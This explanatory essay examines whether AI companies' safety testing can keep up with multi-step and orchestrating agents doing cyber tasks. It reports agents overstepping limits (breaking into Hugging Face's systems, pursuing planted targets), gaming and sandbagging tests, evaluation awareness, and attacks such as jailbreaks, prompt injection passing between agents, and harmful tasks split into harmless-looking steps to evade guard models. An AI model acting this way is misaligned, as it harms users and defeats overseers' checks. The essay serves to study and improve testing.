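# Can a company's safety testing keep pace with AI agents that run other agents and carry out cyber tasks?

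## What does a company test before it releases an AI agent, and what would keeping pace mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what they return. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent can open files, run a program, read the error message and try something else, working for minutes or days before returning a result. The companies that develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release to learn what they can do, how they behave and whether the protections against misuse hold. They designed much of this testing for short exchanges, in which a tester sends a prompt and someone grades the model's reply. It is much less clear whether they can test agents as thoroughly, and fast enough for the results to matter.

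### An agent at work

Suppose an engineer gives an agent the code for a firm's invoicing software and asks it to fix a bug that charges the wrong tax. On its own, the agent's model can only read and write text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and passes back the output.

The agent now starts three sub-agents (agents that another agent starts and directs): one to trace the fault, one to write the correction and one to test the corrected code. This is called orchestration, in which one agent or program splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The engineer may see only a final message saying that the tax fault is fixed and all tests pass.

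All this reading and writing uses tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The token budget is the most text an agent may read and write in one run, which is one complete attempt at a task. If the budget runs out while the last sub-agent is still checking the code, the repair fails, though the same model might have finished it with twice the budget. A larger budget allows more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The transcript of the invoice repair covers four agents, and anyone who wants to know what happened has to read the records of all four.

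### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Before releasing the model behind that agent, a company would test its capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find the tax fault. Since attackers also begin by finding faults, these tests measure whether the model could find and exploit a hole in somebody else's software. Behaviour tests check what the model tends to do unasked, such as deleting the test that keeps failing or using a password it came across in a settings file. Safeguard tests check the measures that stop or limit harm, which include training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, and monitoring. In these tests, testers play the customer who wants a break-in tool and see how far they get.

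OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, gives examples of all three. For capability, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to write working attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data (contamination), so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

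Many cyber tests are simpler than this. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained exercise in which the agent must find a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing multi-step attacks. To describe general ability, testers often quote a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort to make a model show its full ability through tools, prompts and budget. Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

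To test behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from one of its cyber evaluations and added tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Agents in that evaluation had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of solving their assigned tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, pursued these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Both models were tested without production safeguards, so the figures are evidence about the models' tendencies but don't show how often ordinary customers would encounter this behaviour.

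An agent can also reach the right result by a bad route. The invoices may come out correct even though a sub-agent sent the customer list to an outside service. *International joint testing exercise*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests of agents that government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Britain and elsewhere ran together. They concluded that the path an agent takes matters as much as the outcome. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed about 60 to 70% of the safety tasks, whereas chatbots had passed about 99% in an earlier exercise built on conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the dataset was small, so the gap is at most a hint that agents are less safe than chatbots.

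Astra's safeguard figure measures its resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI backs up the refusals with separate filters and account monitoring, which it also has to test.

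A company can't run every test on the same set-up. Testers want the safeguards off when they measure what an agent can do, but testing the safeguards themselves requires having them on exactly as they will be for customers.

### Who does the testing

The firms that build AI models still do much of the testing themselves, even though they have called for independent assessment, according to a November 2026 overview in Business Standard. In-house teams see a model early and can change it when a test goes badly, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it.

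Companies also pay outsiders, either as contractors or through bug bounties, which reward anyone who finds a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's bounty programme has had hundreds of participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out to build an automated system that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as all those participants combined. In October 2026 it declared the goal met, after its own comparison of the system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September.

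Outside evaluators include non-profits, of which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in Berkeley, California) is the best known, and government institutes such as UK AISI. How much they learn depends on what a company lets them see. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its own risk assessment and much other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and did so. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others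 to check. The review is useful scrutiny, but it came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed, so it was not a test before release.

### From a test result to a release decision

A company needs a rule made beforehand to decide what to do after a model writes working attacks on a browser. The rule is usually a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in the company's safety policy, at which stronger safeguards are required.

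OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. At High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September 2026. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's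 leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic relies more on argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (AI that might sabotage the work people rely on it for), and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from individual releases, that brings together test results, safeguards and reasoning. The chief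 executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't promise to follow on its own.

The research threshold shows how little a judgement of this kind can depend on any single test. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if, among other routes, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly a large part of the cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met it, "though this assessment is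 uncertain". The two statements are compatible. But under a policy like this, a weak or late test doesn't trigger a warning, so the people deciding may not notice how much it weakens the argument they rely on.

### What keeping pace would mean

A company's testing keeps pace with its agents if the tests give each agent as much compute as real users could, cover the setups in which people will use it, produce credible results, and finish before the decision they inform.

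Compute matters because a threshold concerns what anyone could do with the model, including someone with money and patience. If testers stop every run at a few million tokens and a customer can pay for fifty million, they have measured a weaker agent than the one on sale. But in the cyber part of the UK AISI exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no additional successes with two open models. The participants warned that this might not hold for more capable models. They advised testers to first plot success against token budget for a comparable model, then set the limit beyond the point where the curve flattens.

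Testing a single model in a plain harness is a poor guide to how an arrangement like the invoice repair's lead agent and three sub-agents will behave. The lead agent might spot a mistake that one agent working alone would miss. It might also split a forbidden job among the sub-agents in pieces, none of which looks forbidden. No company can test every harness its customers will build, so a fair reading of the condition is that it covers the products the company sells and the uses it can foresee.

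Faulty equipment can make test results less credible. UK AISI and its partners found that their two models had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have been due to the equipment rather than the agents. Results can also be less credible if a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model might also do worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Assuming an upper bound is sensible, but someone still has to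 decide where to set it.

The remaining issue is timing. The word "release" can mislead here, because a company makes several decisions about an agent before the public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections. An agent used inside the company can do damage before any customer has access to it. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. Only the night before, it had concluded from evaluations of the previous few days that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. That level calls for safeguards during development, so the result applied to work already under way. Time is even shorter for testers outside the companies, who complained in July 2026 that they could not keep up.

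Rushing also makes the other conditions harder to meet. OpenAI hopes to manage this with quick automated evaluations for frequent releases and occasional deeper studies to check that the quick ones still work. Anthropic (2026) describes the problem in an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, written when agents were far less capable. The company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Even so, some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities, and lengthened the interval to six months so its teams wouldn't have to rush.

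## How much compute does a thorough test of a multi-step agent need?

The compute bill for testing an agent is a multiplication:

cost = tasks × repeats × settings × model versions × cost per run

The tasks are the separate exercises in the test. The repeats are the agent's several attempts at each task, needed because a model's output is partly random and an agent that fails on one run may succeed on another. The settings are the conditions under which testers rerun the whole set, such as safeguards on or off, a small or large token budget, or a different harness. The cost per run is mostly the price of the tokens the agent reads and writes.

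Model versions belong in the formula because a company may keep training a model until shortly before release, and results for one version may not hold for the next. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only the newer one completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

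*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs at each. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for such a run. Testing one model in one setting would therefore cost about 71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550. The $10 average covers only part of AISI's tasks, but every run in that study cost less than $60, and at $60 per run the total would be $21,300.

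Suppose a company tests three versions of its model in four settings, with safeguards on and off in each of two harnesses. The cost rises twelvefold, to $42,600 for 4,260 runs. Testing agents that direct other agents would add more settings.

Five repeats give a rough estimate of what a model can do, but they can't distinguish two agents of similar ability. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that each agent needs about nine passes through a test set to detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 to detect a difference of one. These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of passes, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many passes. If scores on AISI's 71 tasks vary as much from pass to pass as those in the paper, 36 passes would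 take 2,556 runs and cost about $25,600 for each agent. A single pass may be enough for a company that only wants to detect an increase of ten points.

### How long to let an agent run

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to give agents a large token budget. Models tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes, so most of the extra tokens were wasted. AISI and Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, checked whether this was still true by running models released up to November 2025 on part of their private collections of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action by the model and its result. Both used compaction or a similar method, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of a run so the model can continue after its working memory fills up.

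The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. In AISI's part of the study, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. The two organisations did enough runs to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

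Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that every doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Each doubling takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. At that rate, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens a run would add no more points than going from 2 million to 4 million. If the pattern held, a success rate of 50% would need about 660 million tokens a run, and at a constant price per token the $3,550 test would cost around $47,000.

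Agents may not keep improving even at that rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents improved throughout that range, but their gains at the larger budgets were at most logarithmic. At those budgets, letting an agent continue improved the result no faster than simply restarting it many times and keeping the best answer.

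Irregular suggests looking at cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. With a tiny budget per run, hardly any runs succeed, so the cost per success is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already taken a wrong turn. The low point is a sensible estimate of what a thrifty attacker would pay. It is less clearly a good place to stop a safety test, because an attacker who badly wants a particular target may spend much more.

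Everything above concerns cyber tasks, and other tasks behave differently. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared seven benchmarks using up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Their main experiment ran six models five times on each of 398 tasks from five benchmarks, in each of two settings, for a total of 23,880 runs. They added existing results from two AISI cyber tests. The table shows how much the models' scores rose when the token budget went beyond what published tests usually allow, and whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out.

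| Benchmark | Token limit per run | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Still rising at the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 0.3 points | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer models |
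| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 11.9 points | One or two models |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | No figure | All ten models |
| The Last Ones (AISI cyber range) | 100 million | No figure | Three of five models |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The cyber results are more reliable and more relevant here. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

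McFadyen and colleagues found small software gains because they counted only gains beyond the limit in published SWE-Bench Pro tests, which already allow up to about 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this line of research, reports that software engineering performance rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, a range below that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found no token budget in 42 of the 61 sources they checked, so readers of those sources can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short run.

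According to AISI, the medical scores stayed flat because extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run its code or try its exploit and see what happens, but it has nothing to check a medical answer against. If that is right, a company could spend less on tests where extra compute doesn't help and more on tests where it does. But McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness, and scores that stayed flat in it might rise with extra compute in a better one.

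In one setting of the main experiment, an agent could submit up to 999 answers and was told only that each had been received. In the other, it learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 and 13. Somebody breaking into a computer can usually tell whether the break-in worked, so the setting with feedback is closer to a real attack, but it is less like a job where nobody can confirm the answer. A company that wants results for both situations has to pay for two sets of tests.

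Splitting the token budget among several short runs doesn't reliably work better than using it all on one long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the same number of tokens among ten runs raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the chance rose only from 67% to 70%, and the short runs did better only at total budgets of 23 to 30 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each agent ran out of tokens before it had made enough progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

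### Longer tasks need larger budgets

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. To see how quickly the need for tokens grows, AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved each one. It then compared these minimums with the time a skilled human would need. They follow a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

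If b is 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent ten times as many tokens, and if b is 0.7, it takes five times as many. AISI's round numbers, which are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, fit only the top of its range. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with b at 1.0, a week-long task reaches a billion tokens only if a one-minute task takes over 400,000. AISI published these figures before its full analysis, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

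*Think Fast* (2026) suggests a steeper relationship, in which tasks that take humans ten times as long use roughly 15 times the tokens. It counts only reasoning tokens, while an agent also uses tokens to read files and tool output, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. A tester planning for longer tasks would be wise to assume that token use grows at least in proportion to task length.

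AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the range in the last row of the table, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which is 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work.

The token budget therefore changes the main measure of cyber ability. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, so each doubling of the horizon took roughly three times as many tokens.

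The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the two-hour one. In May 2026 the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said then that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high for it to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the new estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the longest task it tested. The increase itself is easier to trust, since agents solved more of the tasks when they had more tokens.

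AISI sensibly keeps the small token cap in some of its work so that it can compare models over time. But the trend it measures also depends on the cap. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that cyber horizons grew about 60% faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

### What one run costs

AISI's $10 average is low for a long task in 2026, and the cost depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, in which an agent spends 2 to 12 hours improving a model, an algorithm or computing software. At public prices, Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $89.90 per task, GLM-5.2 $33.00, GPT-5.5 $16.50, DeepSeek-V4-Pro $4.30 and LongCat-2.0 $3.90.

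Opus had the best results, but GPT-5.5 came close for less than a fifth of the price. When the researchers took the best of each model's three runs, Opus averaged 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.772. The dollar figures are somewhat high because they leave out the discount providers give when a model rereads the same text, which agents do constantly. A lab testing its own model also pays for its own computers instead of paying the public price. Still, the most expensive model cost 23 times as much as the cheapest, so a typical cost per run means little unless the model is named.

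Very long tasks cost even more. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, agents must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. A single run at one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many software benchmarks stop runs at $1 to $10.

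Epoch AI's public ranking tests each model on 30 tasks, three times each, for a total of 90 runs. At $251 per run, that would cost $22,590. The limits of 10 billion tokens and seven days per run are generous, but they would still have cut off the 19-day run.

Testers run fewer repeats when runs are this expensive. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom give AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems with a budget of $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 per system. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem. A model that could solve a given problem one time in five would therefore appear unable to solve it in four out of five tests. Five attempts per problem would raise the chance of seeing at least one solution to 67% and the maximum cost per system to $102,000.

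These prices will soon be out of date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so the same test should cost much less next year. But attackers will also pay less, so a test that matches what they can afford will need a larger token budget.

### Ruling out rare misbehaviour

One successful run is enough to show that an agent can break into a network. Showing that an agent doesn't delete its customers' files takes far more runs, because an agent that deletes them only rarely will still pass most tests.

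Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n of them is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or more at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests and finds that ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials. AISI's 355 capture-the-flag runs give a fair picture of ability, but they could rule out only misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 1 in 118 runs.

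The next table applies the rule at two prices, AISI's $10 average and $200, which is a little less than the 14-hour MirrorCode run cost.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $200 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | $6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3 million | $60 million |

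If customers started a million runs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 incidents a day. The table assumes the agent never misbehaves during the test. If it misbehaves once, ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000.

These sums hold only if a person or program notices every failure. If graders catch only half of them, the tester needs twice as many runs. The runs also have to be independent samples of the work the agent will do. A company could reach 30,000 runs by repeating AISI's 71 tasks about 420 times each, but it would mostly learn how the agent behaves on those 71 tasks.

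Above all, the test has to resemble real use. Kaur lists this as a separate requirement from having enough trials, and more trials can't make up for an unrealistic test. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass 30,000 runs, or 3 million, and still delete files at a customer's office. The 95% figure describes the agent's behaviour under test conditions, and applying it to customers' use requires a further argument that the formula doesn't provide.

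The rule of three also applies to ruling out a dangerous ability. If an agent can break into a certain system once in 1,000 tries, testers who run it five times will almost certainly miss that ability. An attacker paying $10 a try could expect to get in for about $10,000.

Repeated attempts are even harder to reason about when an attack has several steps. Testers often split such an attack into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one and let it try a few times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what it proves if all these tries fail. The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an attack has four steps, each of which works one time in 100, and the agent gets 100 tries in all. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has about one chance in a million of finishing.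 If it keeps its progress, its chance is nearly 2%.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work through a case with four milestones and ten failed tries at each. The tester wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole attack. If failures send the agent back to the start, those 40 tries support the claim for an attacker who makes up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the tries support it for only 10 attempts. The smaller number will often be more realistic, because intruders can often keep a stolen password after the next step fails. Even that number assumes that the agent's chances at each step are no better in a real attack than from the test's prepared positions. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't check this assumption.

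### Which tests a large lab can afford

Measuring ability is cheap for a large lab. Running the cyber suite in four settings on three model versions costs $42,600, less than half of the roughly $100,000 that Li and colleagues spent on model use for their whole study. Even 90 runs at $251 each, repeated in all twelve combinations, cost about $271,000. These figures exclude the cost of the people who build the tests and read the results, but compute prices alone don't justify stopping a cyber agent after a few million tokens.

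A company can also afford to rule out fairly common misbehaviour in short runs. Checking for a rate of 1 in 1,000 at $10 a run costs $360,000 across the same twelve combinations. Checking for a rate of 1 in 10,000 at $200 a run would take 360,000 runs and cost $72 million. If each run lasted 14 hours, 10,000 agents working at once would need three weeks to finish. Whether a lab can spare that much computing power depends on what else it needs its chips for. Checking for a rate of 1 in 100,000 at the same price per run would cost $720 million, so even a rich lab has reason to look for tests that provoke rare failures more often or get more information out of each run.

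## Why does orchestration make an agent harder to test?

A chatbot tester works with something close to what customers will use. With an agent, customers choose its tools, what it may do without asking, and whether it can start sub-agents. Each choice can change the agent's abilities and behavior, so each multiplies the number of set-ups a tester might have to cover.

### Counting the settings

A company might sell three models. Customers could give a model one of four sets of tools and one of three permission levels: reading files, changing them, or running any command. They could also run it alone or in a team of 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents.

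3 models × 4 tool sets × 3 permission levels × 5 team sizes = 180 settings

Testing all 180 settings at $3,550 each costs $639,000. This estimate is too low because it uses the same cost for 16 agents as for one. If token use grows in proportion to team size, the total is almost $4 million.

The four choices affect one another, so testers can't rely on starting from a standard setting and changing one thing at a time, which would take only 12 settings and cost $42,600. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of agent tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, teams under a lead agent averaged 0.631 and single agents 0.349, a gain of about 81%. In a planning game where each move depends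 on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst kind scored 70% lower. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks with many tools, so a result for one tool set may not hold for another.

Kim and colleagues used models that are now about a year old or older, and they tried only 20 tasks per arrangement on two of the six task sets. They also gave teams no more compute than single agents, whereas customers often choose teams to use more compute. The gains from teamwork may therefore be larger in practice.

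Models also respond differently to a change of settings. In the cyber part of the international joint testing exercise, the participating institutes raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. According to UK AISI, one model became less accurate and the other hardly changed. The participants advise testers to try settings on a few representative tasks for each model before running the full test.

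Harnesses can change safety scores too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model was tested without a harness and in three different harnesses, which produced 60,112 graded responses. On average, a multi-agent harness lowered the safety scores by less than one percentage point. A map-reduce harness, which splits a question among sub-agents and merges their answers, lowered them by 7.3 points. But on the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 17 points worse and Llama 4 score 19 points better, so testing a harness with one model may not show how it affects another.

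Gringras's tests grade answers, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent would delete files or misuse a password. The choice of benchmark also explained 33 times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of harness. A company with a small budget might learn more from adding a second kind of test than from adding a fourth harness.

Testers may not control the size of the team. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares a single attacking agent, a lead agent with isolated sub-agents, and a team that shares a communication channel. The lead agent assesses the network and then decides how many other agents to start. Two runs in the same setting can therefore involve teams of different sizes, so testers need more runs to average out the added variation.

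### How errors pass from one agent to the next

If a job takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A gap that is hard to see in tests of single steps can therefore make the difference between an agent that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a step fails less than once in 1,000 tries. A job with 100 different steps would need that many trials for each one, so testers do better to run the whole job.

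The 37% figure is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. A programming agent that writes a faulty line often sees the program crash and tries again. If it repairs half of its errors, its chance of finishing rises to about 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 90%. The simple calculation is more realistic for errors that produce no crash or warning, such as a wrong number in a summary, and for those that nobody can undo, such as an email to the wrong customer. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't.

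Orchestration can improve or worsen an agent's results. A lead agent can check its sub-agents' work, but it may see only their final reports. *BOAD* (2025) examined software repairs where a single agent and a team had different results. The teams did better when a repair affected several parts of the program, because a sub-agent had first searched the code for all of them. Single agents often missed some of these parts or changed unrelated code. In a minority of cases, the team failed where the single agent succeeded, because the lead agent accepted a sub-agent's wrong answer and based the next steps on it.

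Kim and colleagues estimate that teams whose members work independently amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, as estimated from the records of the runs. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

An attacker can exploit the trust between agents. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or file for an agent to obey. If a sub-agent obeys it, its report may pass the instruction to the lead agent, which may pass it to the others. The testing framework *ORBIT* (2026) therefore scores each agent separately: 0 if it refuses, 0.5 if it plans harmful steps without taking them, and 1 if it takes them. It also measures how far the attack spreads through the team. A test that grades only the team's final answer would miss an attack that reached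 three agents before the fourth ignored it.

### Harm in harmless-looking steps

Sub-agents usually know less about a job than the agent that started them, which can hide a harmful purpose. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six steps each and showed the steps, one at a time, to three guard models, which screen requests for harmful content. The guard models rated about 97% of the steps harmless. This figure doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed, because the researchers designed the steps to look harmless, but it does show that a filter has little information to judge by when it sees only one step at a time.

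A person using a chatbot has to split up a harmful task on purpose, but a lead agent splits tasks routinely and may give a sub-agent only the instructions for its own part. Tests that send a harmful request to one model and count refusals therefore can't show what a team of agents would do with the same request. To find out, testers have to give the team the whole task, and whoever grades the run has to see all the parts. Testers also have to check whether the company's monitoring combines the sub-agents' activity or looks at each conversation separately.

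Context can also disappear by accident. Gringras found that his map-reduce harness usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The sub-agents then answered an open question, and another step turned their replies into a choice. Someone who saw only the final score could easily have mistaken this harness fault for a change in the model's safety.

### More compute in the same hours

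A single agent takes its steps one after another, which limits how many tokens it can use in a given time. Twenty sub-agents working at once can use about 20 times as many. If testers stop every run after four hours, the team gets much more compute than the single agent, but if they set the same token limit for both, the team may run out before its members have combined their work.

*WybeCoder* (2026) suggests that a team of agents can make good use of a much larger compute budget than agents working in sequence. It tested AI systems that wrote programs together with proofs that the programs were correct, and measured when starting a second copy of a system helped more than giving the first copy more compute. That point came after about 22 model calls for agents working in sequence, and after about 1,200 for a team built on GPT-5 that divided the problem and shared partial results.

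This result comes from one benchmark, in a field where problems divide neatly into parts. Still, it is a reason not to use the point where a single agent stops improving as the limit for a team. Cyberattacks are an obvious case for a larger limit, because an intruder may have only a few hours before someone notices, and agents can share what they find, as those that broke into Hugging Face did.

### Finding out what a team did

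The joint exercise judged the steps agents took as well as their results, but it tested only agents working alone. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models in nine languages on about 1,500 tasks. Most were translations, since UK AISI lists only 158 tasks in the English set. The tools were simulated, so an agent could try to send money or publish a password without doing damage.

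Some tasks asked for something harmful, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third kind left room for a careless mistake, for example by asking the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Agents could fail by doing harm or by refusing an innocent request.

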